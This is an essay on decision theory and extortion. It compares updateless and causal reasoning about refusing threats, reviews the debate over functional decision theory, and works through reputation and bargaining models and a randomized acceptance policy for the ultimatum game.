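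The exception for accidents is more promising, but Tom may be able to exploit it. If Joe gives in whenever he can see that a threat is an accident, Tom could fake a glitch. This won't work if Joe can read his mind, but Tom could also make real glitches more likely. He might drink before he visits Joe, or give the bomb to a forgetful cousin. The lapse would then be genuine, and Joe could search the mind of whoever is threatening him without finding any plan. Joe would have to know how the lapse came about, just as the target of the sadistic AI had to know how the AI came to enjoy torture.

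Tom can benefit from the exception without planning to. If Joe forgives lapses, Tom gets his shoes shined whenever he forgets, so he has no reason to remember. But if Joe refuses whatever the cause, a lapse will kill Tom, which gives him a very good reason to write himself a reminder.

The break-even probabilities for threats also apply to faked accidents. Faking one is worthwhile for the Baron only if he is more than 91% sure of fooling the Countess, while the stranger needs just over a 1% chance of success. An exception that is fairly safe against the Baron may therefore encourage the stranger to fake an accident.

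### How many mistakes a refuser can afford

Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how often each policy leads to a threat. Let *e* be the probability that a refuser receives a threat, through some error on the threatener's part, and *t* the probability that a payer receives one. Let *L* be what the target loses by refusing a threat and *D* what she loses by paying. A policy of refusing costs her *eL* on average and a policy of paying costs her *tD*, so an updateless target refuses when

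*eL* < *tD*.

The Countess loses 100 by refusing a threat and 10 by paying. If every Baron threatens a payer, *t* is 1, and refusing is better while *e* is below 10%. This is the same limit as for the unresponsive Barons earlier, but here *e* covers every reason a Baron might threaten a refuser, including lapses, honest misreadings and malice.

A Baron who sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer will usually also sometimes mistake a payer for a refuser. Suppose he reads the Countess correctly with probability *a*, whatever her policy is, and threatens her exactly when he thinks she would pay. Then he threatens her with probability *e* = 1 − *a* if she would refuse and *t* = *a* if she would pay.

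| Chance that the Baron reads her correctly | Average loss if she refuses | Average loss if she pays |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 9.9 |
| 95% | 5 | 9.5 |
| 91% | 9 | 9.1 |
| 85% | 15 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 |

She should refuse only if he is right more than about 91% of the time. In the last row he is right only half the time, so she receives threats equally often under either policy. Refusing then prevents no threats, so paying is better whenever she would lose less by paying than by refusing.

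The target can apply the condition separately to each kind of threat she can recognize. Suppose that 2% of Barons make a visibly accidental threat whatever her policy is. She loses 2 on average if she refuses these threats and 0.2 if she pays. If her leniency leads other Barons to contrive accidents, she has to pay them too, but paying still saves her money until real and contrived accidents together come from 20% of Barons. An exception for accidental threats is therefore worth making even if some are faked, as long as the fakes don't greatly outnumber the real ones.

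A policy can also take the rescue party into account. Refusing threats keeps the target free until the party lands, but after that the bomber has time for perhaps one more demand. Suppose the target had planned from the beginning to refuse until he saw rescuers and then give in. He would risk losing a coconut, or possibly something more valuable, at the last minute, but he would no longer risk being blown up on the beach. From his prior, this looks like the better plan, as long as it doesn't weaken the deterrent before the rescuers arrive. Parfit rules the plan out by assuming that only an unqualified disposition would have worked. Without that assumption, an updateless target may well hand over the coconut, as Parfit recommends.

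The condition is harder to use when the target is unsure what kind of threatener she faces. Say the Countess starts with a 5% credence that the Baron threatens everyone. If he doesn't, she expects him to threaten every payer and to threaten a refuser by mistake 2% of the time. Her value for *e* is 6.9%, so she adopts a policy of refusing. When a demand arrives anyway, her credence that this Baron threatens everyone should rise to about 72%. She may then be tempted to pay, since it now seems likely that her policy could never have stopped him.

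An updateless Countess still refuses. She already accounted for this sort of Baron when she chose her policy, and she can't pay him without also paying the others, because their demands look the same to her. If she paid everyone who threatened her despite her policy, she would have a policy of paying. But her refusal relies heavily on her prior, and the updateless rule doesn't correct an unreasonable one. If she should have started with a 20% credence that the Baron threatens everyone, *e* would have been 21.6% and paying would have been much better.

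### The same dispute over functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) reopened the argument between Parfit and Gauthier. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) claim that FDT agents resist extortion without needing to bind themselves beforehand. They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators working out the same sum. If one gave a different answer, the other would too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. If the predictor makes mistakes, the dependence is weaker but still exists.

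The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a case in which someone can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin him. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people will react, but not infallible. The victim will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not send a useful signal to anyone. An FDT agent refuses, because a refuser would probably not have received the demand. Schwarz finds this insane because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once the demand has arrived.

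One of Schwarz's readers replied in 2022 that an FDT agent might well pay. If the blackmailer sometimes sends demands without regard to the victim's policy, paying is best below a certain price, which one can work out. Schwarz agreed that this depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but pointed out that a sufficiently reliable blackmailer would still lead to the result he objects to.

Both are right. Suppose, as the reader did, that ruin costs the victim $100,000. Refusing a demand for $1 is then the better policy only if refusers receive fewer than one threat for every 100,000 that payers receive. A blackmailer who is right 99.99% of the time is extremely reliable by ordinary standards, yet an updateless victim should pay him. The case that troubles Schwarz is therefore much rarer than his description suggests, but it is possible.

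*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives an example in which the predictor is reliable enough. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes it. The right box is empty, and he must pay $100 to take it. A long-dead predictor simulated him and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that he would take the right one. She gets one in a trillion trillion such predictions wrong. She left a note saying that she predicted he would take the right box, so the bomb is in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

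MacAskill thinks the agent should obviously pay the $100, but by his reading of FDT, the agent should take the left box and burn. This choice has the same form as a refuser's choice after a mistaken threat, although nobody in the example makes a threat. In both cases, the agent can pay a small amount or accept a disaster, and an agent who would accept the disaster almost never has to face it. In MacAskill's example, such an agent faces it only if the predictor has made a mistake, which happens once in a trillion trillion predictions.

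The same calculation gives the updateless answer. Always taking the right box costs $100 each time, while always taking the left box kills the agent once in a trillion trillion cases. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless he values his life at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars.

MacAskill argues that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he thinks any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of his situation and of what each act would bring him should take the act that brings him the most, because there is no uncertainty left for a theory of expected value to deal with.

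Abram Demski, a decision theorist who had commented on a draft of the critique, defended the left box. UDT is supposed to maximize expected value as judged from its prior, and the description of Bomb implies that things could have gone differently. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. We can then judge each kind of agent by how well it does across all possible outcomes, and the agent who takes the left box nearly always saves $100. Another defender compared the critics to a gambler who takes an excellent bet, loses despite odds of a trillion trillion to one in the bet's favor, and concludes that the bet was irrational.

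MacAskill offered a counterexample to judging choices from the prior. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and found she prefers hummus. From her prior, avocado looks better, yet she should obviously order hummus. Demski replied, correctly, that the best policy from her prior is to order whichever she turns out to prefer. An updateless agent uses what it learns, and in most situations it acts just as an updating agent would. The two act differently when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do after learning something.

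*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence published in August 2025, relies on that dependence. It argues that if the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure, critics can't hold the prediction fixed while varying the agent's choice. This is a fair account of how FDT works, but it won't persuade Schwarz, who understands that FDT evaluates choices this way and rejects it for that reason.

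Another reply is that MacAskill does not say what the agent saw in the predictor's simulation. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it looks empty and the right box when there is a bomb in the left. An agent with this policy pays nothing unless the predictor errs, in which case he pays $100 and lives. The difficulty arises only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

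A real agent would also have doubts about the predictor. Suppose he values his life at $1 million, and his prior gives even a one-in-5,000 chance that the story about the predictor is false and the bomb is there whatever he would have chosen. Then taking the left box costs him $200 on average and taking the right box costs $100, so he should take the right box. Bomb counts against FDT only if the agent trusts the predictor almost completely, and it is hard to have reliable intuitions about such an agent.

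Still, both the example and versions of Schwarz's case are possible, so the disagreement can't be explained by carelessly constructed examples. The disagreement is clearest in the Countess's case. Suppose *e* is 5% and *t* is 1. Refusing is then the better policy by 5 units, but once a mistaken threat has come, paying is the better act by 90 units. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about which one determines what it is rational to do.

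MacAskill proposes judging agents by whether it is best to be that kind of agent, and judging acts by whether they are the best available. On this view, the Countess is the right kind of agent but does the wrong thing when she refuses. This is essentially Parfit's view. Schwarz compares theories by how well agents who follow them do in a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. CDT usually does better than FDT by that test. FDT's defenders also count how often each kind of agent ends up in each problem. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

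The disagreement is partly over the word "rational", but it also affects what people do. Someone who agrees with Parfit can want to be a refuser, but she can't become one just by deciding to refuse. When the threat comes, she will judge the act by itself and give in, and a good predictor will foresee this. She needs a pill like Joe's, or some other way to bind herself, and if she found an antidote after a mistaken threat had arrived, she would take it. An updateless agent refuses without a pill, so it has no use for an antidote. This protects it better against anyone who can predict whether an antidote will turn up, but leaves it worse off on the rare occasions when a threat arrives by mistake.

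Schwarz suggests another way to make an agent resist blackmail, by changing what it wants. A CDT agent with a vengeful streak would rather ruin himself along with the blackmailer than submit, so refusing is his best act as well as his best policy. For this to work on the Countess, she would have to value spiting the Baron at more than 90 units.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear deterrence. A leader who wants above all to minimize harm has the most to gain from deterring an attack. But retaliating would only add to the harm, so she cannot sincerely intend it. MacIntosh argues that she should first revise her aims so that retaliating would serve them.

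Changing one's aims removes the conflict between act and policy, but a mistaken threat does just as much damage. A vengeful Countess still loses her reputation when the Baron threatens her by mistake, though she minds it less. Her spite may also be less discriminating than a policy. Unless she wants revenge only on people who meant to threaten her, she will refuse in cases where an updateless agent would make an exception.

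### Retaliation

A vengeful target may retaliate as well as refuse. When the Countess refuses, the Baron decides whether to disclose the letters. If she retaliates, she accepts a further loss in order to harm him. The 2010 thread on blackmail raised spiteful retaliation as an alternative to ignoring the AI. Retaliation needs a separate calculation because it can deter threats that refusal does not.

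Refusal does little to deter the stranger, who loses only 0.1 when a threat fails and so threatens the Countess on a 2% chance of payment. A small act of revenge can be enough to stop him, because the threat is no longer worth making at that chance if he expects her to inflict a further loss of just over 0.1 whenever she refuses. The same revenge would have much less effect on the Baron, who already loses 100 when she refuses.

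Retaliation can't prevent a true lapse either. Tom forgot that Joe would let him blow himself up, and he would have forgotten about any lesser punishment too. At most, the prospect of punishment might make people like Tom take more care beforehand.

Suppose the Countess loses 20 by retaliating, so that she loses 120 from every mistaken threat instead of 100. Retaliating is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one in six of the threats that would otherwise reach her as a refuser. It probably will if most of those threats come from gamblers like the stranger, but if most come from lapses, she loses the extra 20 each time to punish people she could not have deterred.

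Once a threat has been made, retaliation raises the same question about acts and policies as refusal does. The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Gauthier that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against a nuclear attack, but denied that it would be rational to actually retaliate. Gauthier answered that one can't accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replied that the policy doesn't require the acts, because only the intention deters, and when it succeeds nobody retaliates. He regards the acts that follow from a useful disposition as its unwelcome side effects. But an agent whose intentions other people can read may be unable to have the intention without the acts that follow from it, so the updateless agent accepts both.

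A target can also pay first and retaliate afterwards. Suppose the Countess pays the Baron 10 and then spends 2 to inflict a loss of 12 on him. He ends up 2 worse off than if he had left her alone, so he won't threaten her if he foresees this. If he threatens her by mistake, she loses 12 instead of the 100 she would lose by refusing. At an error rate of 5%, her average loss is 0.6 instead of 5.

However, this policy is less effective when the Baron is uncertain. He should stay silent if he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that she will refuse to pay. If he is sure she will pay, he should stay silent only if he thinks the chance of revenge is above 83%. A lower chance would deter him if she threatened a greater loss, but she would probably lose more by inflicting it.

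She must also be free to act once she has paid. If the Baron keeps copies of the letters, he can threaten to disclose them unless she leaves him alone, and she faces the same choice again. The man on the island is in a better position, because the bomb no longer protects the bomber once the man has handed over the coconut and been rescued. The man can then do as he likes about the coconut.

In all these cases the target knows that she has received a threat. But if she hasn't heard about the newspaper's offer, she may mistake the Baron's fair warning for blackmail. If she then retaliates, she attacks someone who offered her a good bargain, and he may treat her attack as unprovoked and retaliate in turn.

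## When the threatener cannot tell updateless targets from others

In the United States, a prosecutor can threaten a defendant with many charges and a very long sentence, then offer to accept a guilty plea to a lesser charge. Most defendants accept. When one refuses, the prosecutor takes him to trial and seeks the maximum sentence, so that later defendants will believe the threat.

Stuart Armstrong described this practice in a 2014 post, *Blackmail, continued*, as a problem for the rule that one should always refuse. A defendant who announces in advance that he rejects such offers invites the prosecutor to make an example of him. Armstrong accepts that if every defendant were a UDT agent, all of them would refuse and nobody would make the threats. He also accepts that if everyone were perfectly rational and could read minds, the prosecutor would leave the UDT agents alone, because punishing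 them would not influence anyone else. But real people don't meet those conditions, so he concludes that "even a perfect UDT agent must, it seems, sometimes succumb to blackmail."

### Refusing in a minority

A reply under the post imagined ten UDT agents among 1,000 CDT agents but gave no payoffs, so we can use the Baron's from the Countess example. Suppose he holds letters from all 1,010 people and cannot tell which of them are updateless. He gains 10 from each target who pays and loses 100 on each who refuses, because he then discloses the letter. If he threatens them all, the CDT targets pay him 10,000 in total and the ten updateless targets' refusals cost him 1,000. He comes out 9,000 ahead, so threatening everyone is well worthwhile. Each updateless target loses 100 instead of 10, and her refusal prevents no threats, so the ten should pay, judged from their priors.

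Updateless targets should refuse if there are enough of them. By the same break-even calculation as for a single threat, the Baron profits only if the chance that a random target pays is above 10/11. Threatening everyone therefore stops being worthwhile once more than one in eleven people would refuse, which here means 92 people.

| Updateless targets among the 1,010 | Baron's total if he threatens everyone and they refuse | Loss to each of them under a policy of refusing | Loss to each of them under a policy of paying |
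|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 | 4,600 | 100 | 10 |
| 91 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 92 | −20 | 0 | 10 |

In the last row the Baron threatens nobody, so the 918 CDT targets are protected too, without contributing to it. This works only if the 92 reason alike, so that each can treat her own choice as deciding what all of them do. If only half of them refused, 46 people would lose 100 each and the Baron would keep making threats.

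The stranger loses only 0.1 by disclosing, so he is much harder to stop. He would break even with ten payers and 1,000 refusers, since ten payments of 10 cover 1,000 losses of 0.1.

The Baron acts on his estimate of how common refusers are, which may be wrong. If 12% of the 1,010 would refuse but he believes that 5% would, he threatens everyone and loses about 3,200, and each refuser loses 100. The updateless targets have to allow for this possible error before they choose a policy. Refusing is better for them only if they are more than 90% confident that he knows there are too many refusers for his threats to be worthwhile.

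An audience also makes the Baron's threats more believable. When he dealt with the Countess alone, he needed some way to bind himself, because disclosing after a refusal only hurt him. With 1,000 paying targets watching, he has an ordinary reason to disclose, because they might stop paying if he let the ten refusers off. He spends 1,000 to protect an income of 10,000. He might even threaten someone he knew to be updateless. If disclosing her letters frightened eleven waverers into paying, he would gain 110 at a cost of 100. Armstrong is describing this situation when he says that the refuser becomes a sacrifice.

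To get a small group past the threshold, one commenter proposed that UDT agents set up a common fund against blackmail and advertise their membership. Another thought that all the targets should reward whoever would lose least by refusing, including CDT agents. In the Baron's case, the ten updateless targets need 82 more refusers. A CDT target who expects disclosure loses 90 more by refusing than by paying, so she will refuse if someone guarantees her slightly more than 90 afterwards. The ten would have to guarantee about 7,400 in total. If the Baron knows about the guarantee and believes it, he threatens nobody and they pay nothing. If he hasn't heard of it, each of the ten owes about 740 and also loses 100 from disclosure. They should offer the guarantee only if they are about 99% sure that it will deter him.

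Another commenter objected that Armstrong's prosecutor is too clever. In the commenter's view, a real prosecutor behaves like a short computer script that threatens many charges, accepts a plea if it gets one, and otherwise seeks the maximum, whatever the defendant signals. The reply was that prosecutors follow the script because it works and their superiors reward results. The objector answered that the script would still work if a few defendants refused to plead, and that prosecutors would respond only if most defendants credibly refused or if trials were a significant burden on prosecutors.

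These two conditions are equivalent. In the notation used earlier for a single threat, threatening everyone stops being worthwhile when the share of refusers exceeds *g*/(*g* + *c*). That share is a majority if the prosecutor loses less from a trial than he gains from a plea, and can be a small minority if he loses much more. One participant had seen estimates that over 90% of cases end in pleas, and argued that the courts could not cope if defendants stopped pleading guilty. They also recalled reading about an attempt to organize defendants in one district to refuse all bargains. They did not remember how it turned out, but guessed that it had failed because each defendant does better by defecting. That is a good reason for CDT defendants to defect, but updateless defendants could hold out together if there were enough of them and each knew it.

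### The other threateners she might have met

The best policy also depends on what kinds of threatener a target expects to meet. Suppose the Countess can recognize a Baron who threatens everyone, whether or not they would pay. As with visibly accidental threats, she should pay him if few other Barons would imitate him as a result, and refuse if many would.

The Baron in front of her is the same in both cases, and her refusal wouldn't have stopped him in either. She treats him differently because of Barons she might have met instead. To predict what an updateless agent will do in one encounter, one therefore also has to know which other encounters the agent thought possible when it chose its policy, and how likely it thought they were. A threatener who is sure that his target is updateless can still mispredict her if he is wrong about her prior.

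### Signals and imitators

One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post pointed out that the proportions no longer matter if UDT agents can credibly distinguish themselves. The Baron would then skip the ten refusers and threaten only the 1,000 payers, earning 10,000 instead of 9,000. The reply was that the CDT targets must also know that he can tell the two groups apart. Otherwise they may see refusers escape unharmed and conclude that refusing would work for them too. Whether an updateless target can resist thus depends on the other targets as well as on her and the threatener.

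Suppose the signal is a public declaration that one never pays, and the Baron leaves alone anyone who makes it. CDT targets then have a reason to make it too. If *m* of them do, he earns 10,000 − 10*m* by respecting the signal and 9,000 by ignoring it, so he should ignore it once *m* exceeds 100. At that point fewer than one in eleven of the people making the declaration mean it, which is the same threshold as before, applied to the people who signal instead of the whole population.

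A useful signal must therefore be hard for a CDT target to copy, and the threatener must be able to read it. Verified source code would meet the first condition, but it is useless if the Baron cannot read code. It also doesn't solve the problem of the onlookers. They learn nothing about their own prospects if they believe the Baron spared someone because he had read her program, but if they believe he lost his nerve, some of them will refuse, and he may decide it is safer to spare nobody.

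A target who ignores threats can also seem to give in to them, if the threatener demands something the target would have done anyway. A doctor in Finland commented on Armstrong's post that relatives often threatened complaints or bad press unless the hospital sent a fairly healthy elderly patient straight to a nursing home. The doctor had never given in, but in a couple of cases the relatives demanded what the doctor already thought was medically right, and the doctor worried about the signal sent by doing it. Relatives who know only what was demanded and what happened will think the threats worked.

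### Threats that come one after another

So far each target has received one threat, and her answer has affected only that one. A target who expects more threats has a further reason to refuse. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, giving in encourages others to extort the same person, so giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost her much more than $10,000. This reason is causal, so a CDT target can act on it.

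Game theorists had trouble making this argument work. In the standard model, due to Reinhard Selten, a chain store has shops in several towns, and a local competitor in each town decides in turn whether to enter the market. If one enters, the chain can share the market or start a costly price war. Here the competitors are threateners and the chain is their target. Entering is making a threat, sharing is paying, and fighting is refusing and taking the harm. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs, with *b* between 0 and 1.

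| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | *a* |
| Threat, and the target pays | *b* | 0 |
| Threat, and the target refuses | *b* − 1 | −1 |

The Baron's and the Countess's payoffs fit this table after rescaling, with *b* = 1/11 and *a* = 1/9. We have to assume that each new Baron holds different letters, so that later Barons can still make threats after one disclosure.

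Selten showed that the target cannot discourage later threats by refusing early ones if the number of threateners is finite and everyone's payoffs are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on). The target pays the last threatener, because there are no later threats to discourage. The next-to-last threatener knows this, so he knows that refusing him would gain her nothing, and she pays him too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier threatener, back to the first. Even if she had refused every threat so far, the next threatener would expect her to pay.

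Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption. Each threatener now has a small credence *p* that the target is "strong", meaning that she prefers fighting. In our case this is the credence that she is resolute, with a policy of refusing that doesn't change with what she predicts of the other side. An updateless refuser would count, since a threatener cares only about what she does. Later threateners see how she answered the earlier ones and revise *p* accordingly. Kreps and Wilson found that with *n* threateners left, including the one now deciding, he stays away if

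*p* > *b*ⁿ.

When only one threatener is left, an ordinary target pays, so the chance of refusal is *p*. A threat is worth *b* − *p*, and the threatener stays away if *p* is greater than *b*. This is the same condition as for a single threat, written in different notation.

With two threateners left, an ordinary target might refuse to look resolute to the last one. Suppose *p* is below *b*. If she always refused, he would learn nothing from a refusal and would threaten her anyway. If she never refused, a single refusal would convince him that she was resolute, so she would want to refuse. In equilibrium, she refuses just often enough that a refusal raises his credence to *b*, where he is indifferent. By Bayes' rule, his credence after a refusal is *p* divided by the total chance of refusal, so that chance must be *p*/*b*. The next-to-last threatener stays away if this chance exceeds *b*,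 that is, if *p* > *b*².

With three rounds left, a refusal has to raise the next threatener's credence to *b*². The total chance of refusal is then *p*/*b*², which exceeds *b* when *p* > *b*³. Each extra round multiplies this threshold for *p* by *b*.

These factors shrink quickly. If *b* is 1/2 and the threateners think there is one chance in a thousand that the target is resolute, they stay away as long as ten or more of them remain, because (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024. In a series of 100 threateners, the first 91 leave her alone even though each is 99.9% sure that she is an ordinary target.

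### Why an ordinary target imitates a resolute one

The early threateners stay away because they expect even an ordinary target to refuse them. If she pays, everyone learns that she is ordinary, and Selten's argument applies to all the remaining rounds. She loses 1 now if she refuses, but if she pays, she loses *a* in every later round in which she would otherwise have been left alone. If *a* is above 1, as Kreps and Wilson assume in their main case, being left alone in one later round is enough to make up for the loss from refusing.

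The imitation breaks down near the end. In Kreps and Wilson's example, *b* is 1/2 and *p* is 1/10. With four or more threateners left, nobody threatens her. With three left, the threshold is 1/8, which is above *p*, so the next threatener threatens her. An ordinary target refuses him one time in three, so the total chance of refusal is 40%. If she refuses, the others raise their credence that she is resolute from 10% to 25%. If she pays, they all threaten her and she pays them all. A resolute target refuses every time, so she suffers the full harm of these late threats, which are worth making only because ordinary targets stop imitating her.

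The exact rule does not apply to the Countess, because her *a* is only 1/9. Refusing loses her 90 more than paying, and each threat she prevents saves her 10. Kreps and Wilson say that the basic structure is the same for values of *a* below 1, with threateners still staying away when enough rounds remain. In the last rounds, play is more complicated, and a threatener's choice also depends on the recent history of play.

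A step from their reasoning gives a bound that applies to her. A Baron threatens only if he thinks the chance of refusal is at most one in eleven, so a refusal multiplies the credence that she is resolute by at least eleven. If that credence starts at 0.1%, it is at least 1.1% after one refusal and 12.1% after two. The second figure is above one in eleven, so no later Baron who knows her record will threaten her. Two refusals leave her 180 worse off than two payments would. Even an ordinary Countess should accept that loss if she would otherwise face more than eighteen further demands.

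A reputation helps much less against people like the stranger. His *b* is about 0.99, so each refusal may multiply his credence by as little as 1.01. If his credence starts at one in a thousand, it could take nearly 700 refusals to put him off.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results by assuming a different kind of doubt. In their model, the firm certainly loses money by fighting, but its competitors think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing. A firm that fights because of such a rule is closer to an updateless refuser, who takes no pleasure in refusing. If the firm fails to fight even once, it permanently loses its reputation. Any firm willing to fight with a given number of markets left is also willing to fight with more left.

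Their competitors differ as well, and some have such poor alternatives that they would enter even if they were certain of a fight. Let *q* be the share of threateners like this, and *ρ* the weight that the target gives to the next encounter relative to the present one. With the Countess's payoffs, their condition for a reputation to be worth building when the series of threats is very long becomes

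*ρ*(1 − *q*) > 0.9.

If she cares about the next encounter as much as this one, *ρ* is 1 and the condition holds when fewer than one threatener in ten is undeterrable. An updateless Countess has the same limit for a single threat. If *ρ* is 0.95, the limit falls to about one in twenty, and if *ρ* is below 0.9, no reputation justifies refusing. A patient CDT target with a long future therefore refuses under nearly the same conditions as an updateless one, but she stops refusing when few encounters remain or when nobody is watching.

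### When being mistaken for someone else helps

In Armstrong's example, updateless agents suffer because the threatener cannot tell them from ordinary people, but in the chain-store models the same inability protects them. If 10 of 1,010 people are updateless, the Baron's credence that a given person is resolute is about 1%. This is far too low to deter him if each person receives only one threat. But when each person faces a long series of Barons who know her record, one refusal raises the credence above one in eleven, which is enough to make later Barons leave her alone. Ordinary targets then have a reason to refuse as well.

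This depends heavily on the records being accurate. In the models, later threateners see every payment. But a blackmail victim who pays wants to keep the matter quiet, and the blackmailer may want to keep a profitable victim to himself. The next Baron may therefore be unable to tell someone who has paid ten times from someone who has never been threatened. This weakens an ordinary target's reason to refuse, because paying in secret doesn't ruin her reputation.

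Kreps and Wilson report an observation by Milgrom that a target can deter threats even if every threatener knows she is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it. She may refuse an early threat to protect her reputation with later threateners, and an early threatener who foresees this will not threaten her.

Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get almost any outcome from this kind of model by choosing the initial doubt cleverly enough, though they had no theorem to prove it, and they said that game theory doesn't help anyone choose that doubt. The models show that a one-in-a-thousand credence in resolute targets can have large effects, but not that threateners have that credence rather than, say, an equally small one in targets who enjoy paying. An updateless agent deciding whether to rely on its reputation therefore has to guess which odd possibilities threateners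 take seriously.

### When the threatener may be resolute too

The target has had the advantage so far because only her character was in doubt. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single competitor who faces the same firm repeatedly and may be the sort that enters even when certain of a fight. In our terms, the Baron may be someone who keeps threatening however often the Countess refuses. Each side now has a reputation to protect. In each round, an ordinary Baron and an ordinary Countess each give in with a small probability and otherwise hold out. Holding out hurts them both in that round, but whoever gives in is worse off for the rest of the game. This happens only if both sides have a stake in later rounds, because a Baron who plays only once has little reason to fight for his reputation.

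*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyses this kind of standoff. Two people have to divide a sum of money, which is worth less to them the longer they take. Each may be obstinate, meaning that he always demands a fixed share, accepts that share or more, and rejects anything less. The two fixed shares add up to more than the whole sum. A rational bargainer can pretend to be obstinate, and once he stops pretending, he in effect accepts the other side's demand.

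When one bargainer is known to be rational and the other might be obstinate, they agree almost at once if they can make offers frequently. Either the bargainer known to be rational gives in, or the other settles for at least as much as an obstinate bargainer would demand. This holds however small the probability of obstinacy is.

Agreement is delayed when both sides may be obstinate. Suppose each demands 60%, each is obstinate with probability 1%, and the money loses 1% of its value per day. A rational bargainer can take 40% now or wait in the hope of 60%. Waiting a day costs him 1% of his 40%, or 0.4% of the money, and he gains an extra 20% if the other side concedes. He is therefore indifferent between conceding and waiting if the other side concedes with a probability of 2% per day. In equilibrium both sides concede at this rate, and the longer one side holds out, the more likely it is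 to be obstinate. Half the time they agree within about 17 days, but two rational bargainers may hold out for up to 230. If neither side has conceded by then, both are obstinate, and each is certain that the other is.

In 98% of cases both bargainers are rational, and an immediate equal split would have given each half. Instead each expects to get 40%, so delay destroys a fifth of the value on average. A threat that does its damage gradually, such as a siege or a series of disclosures, would produce a similar loss if neither side could rule out that the other was resolute.

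Abreu and Gul's formulas also show that, when the two sides are unequal, a bargainer is stronger if he is more likely to be obstinate, if the other side is less patient, or if his own demand is smaller. Suppose one side still demands 60% but the other demands 70%. The greedier bargainer must concede immediately about 68% of the time. His opponent would get only 30% by conceding, so waiting a day costs the opponent 0.3% of the money. The greedier bargainer would get 40% by conceding, so waiting costs him 0.4%. Each gains an extra 30% if the other side concedes. The opponent will therefore hold out even if the greedier bargainer's probability of conceding is only 1% per day, while the greedier bargainer holds out only if his opponent's is about 1.3%. Because a greedy bargainer who is only pretending to be obstinate concedes at the slower rate, he takes longer to convince his opponent that he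 is obstinate, and he can make up for this only by conceding often at the start.

Making obstinate people rarer doesn't necessarily remove the delay. In the example with two demands of 60%, the expected loss is a fifth of the value whether one person in a hundred is obstinate or one in a million, because a rational bargainer has only one obstinate demand to imitate. With a rich range of obstinate demands, Abreu and Gul show that delay and waste disappear as obstinacy becomes rare. Two equally patient bargainers then each get close to half.

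In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested this model in laboratory experiments with obstinate types. The other subjects imitated these types, as the theory predicts.

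## Answering an unfair demand that may be an honest mistake

Someone who holds out for 60% of a sum of money may be obstinate, or pretending to be, but he may also sincerely believe that 60% is his fair share. If the other side always refuses such demands, both lose the money even when the disagreement is honest. If it always accepts, people have a reason to demand 60% whatever they believe. Yudkowsky has suggested accepting an unfair offer some of the time.

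### The ultimatum game

Economists study take-it-or-leave-it demands with the ultimatum game, in which two people divide a sum of money. The proposer names a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, each gets the proposed share. If she rejects it, both get nothing. They play only once.

CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, part of an economics textbook, explains that a purely self-interested responder would accept any offer. A proposer who expected to meet such a responder would offer as little as possible. But in experiments the unit describes, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%, and nobody accepted an offer of zero.

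Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, works out what different decision theories recommend when the sum is $10. A CDT responder takes $1, because rejecting it can't change an offer the proposer has already made. An updateless responder compares policies, since the proposer may have predicted her policy before he chose his offer. Against a CDT proposer who can read her policy, she does best by rejecting anything under $9. He then offers her $9, because $1 is better for him than nothing.

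She can't safely make that demand of everyone, since another updateless agent may be just as unwilling to give way. Yudkowsky therefore looks for a policy of holding out for a fair share and no more. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If she rejects every lower offer, she and a proposer who thinks her fair share is $4.99 will both get nothing. But if she accepts every lower offer, proposers who foresee this will offer her less.

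### Accepting some of the time

Yudkowsky's solution appears in a web novel, where older children teach it to younger ones who have 12 units to divide. They take 6:6 as the fair split. If the proposer offers 7:5, keeping 7 for himself, the responder should accept with a probability slightly less than 6/7. His expected gain is then slightly less than the 6 units he could have had for certain by offering the fair split. If he offers 8:4, she should accept with a probability slightly less than 6/8.

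| Split (proposer : responder) | She accepts just under | Proposer's average is just under | Responder's average is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:5 | 86% | 6 | 4.3 |
| 8:4 | 75% | 6 | 3 |
| 9:3 | 67% | 6 | 2 |
| 11:1 | 55% | 6 | 0.5 |

She goes slightly below these limits so that a greedier offer always leaves the proposer slightly worse off. For an offer of *q* dollars out of 10, Yudkowsky gives the acceptance probability

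*p* = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01.

Without the exponent, the proposer would average exactly $5 whatever he offered, but with it he averages about $4.99 if he offers $4 and $4.97 if he offers $1.

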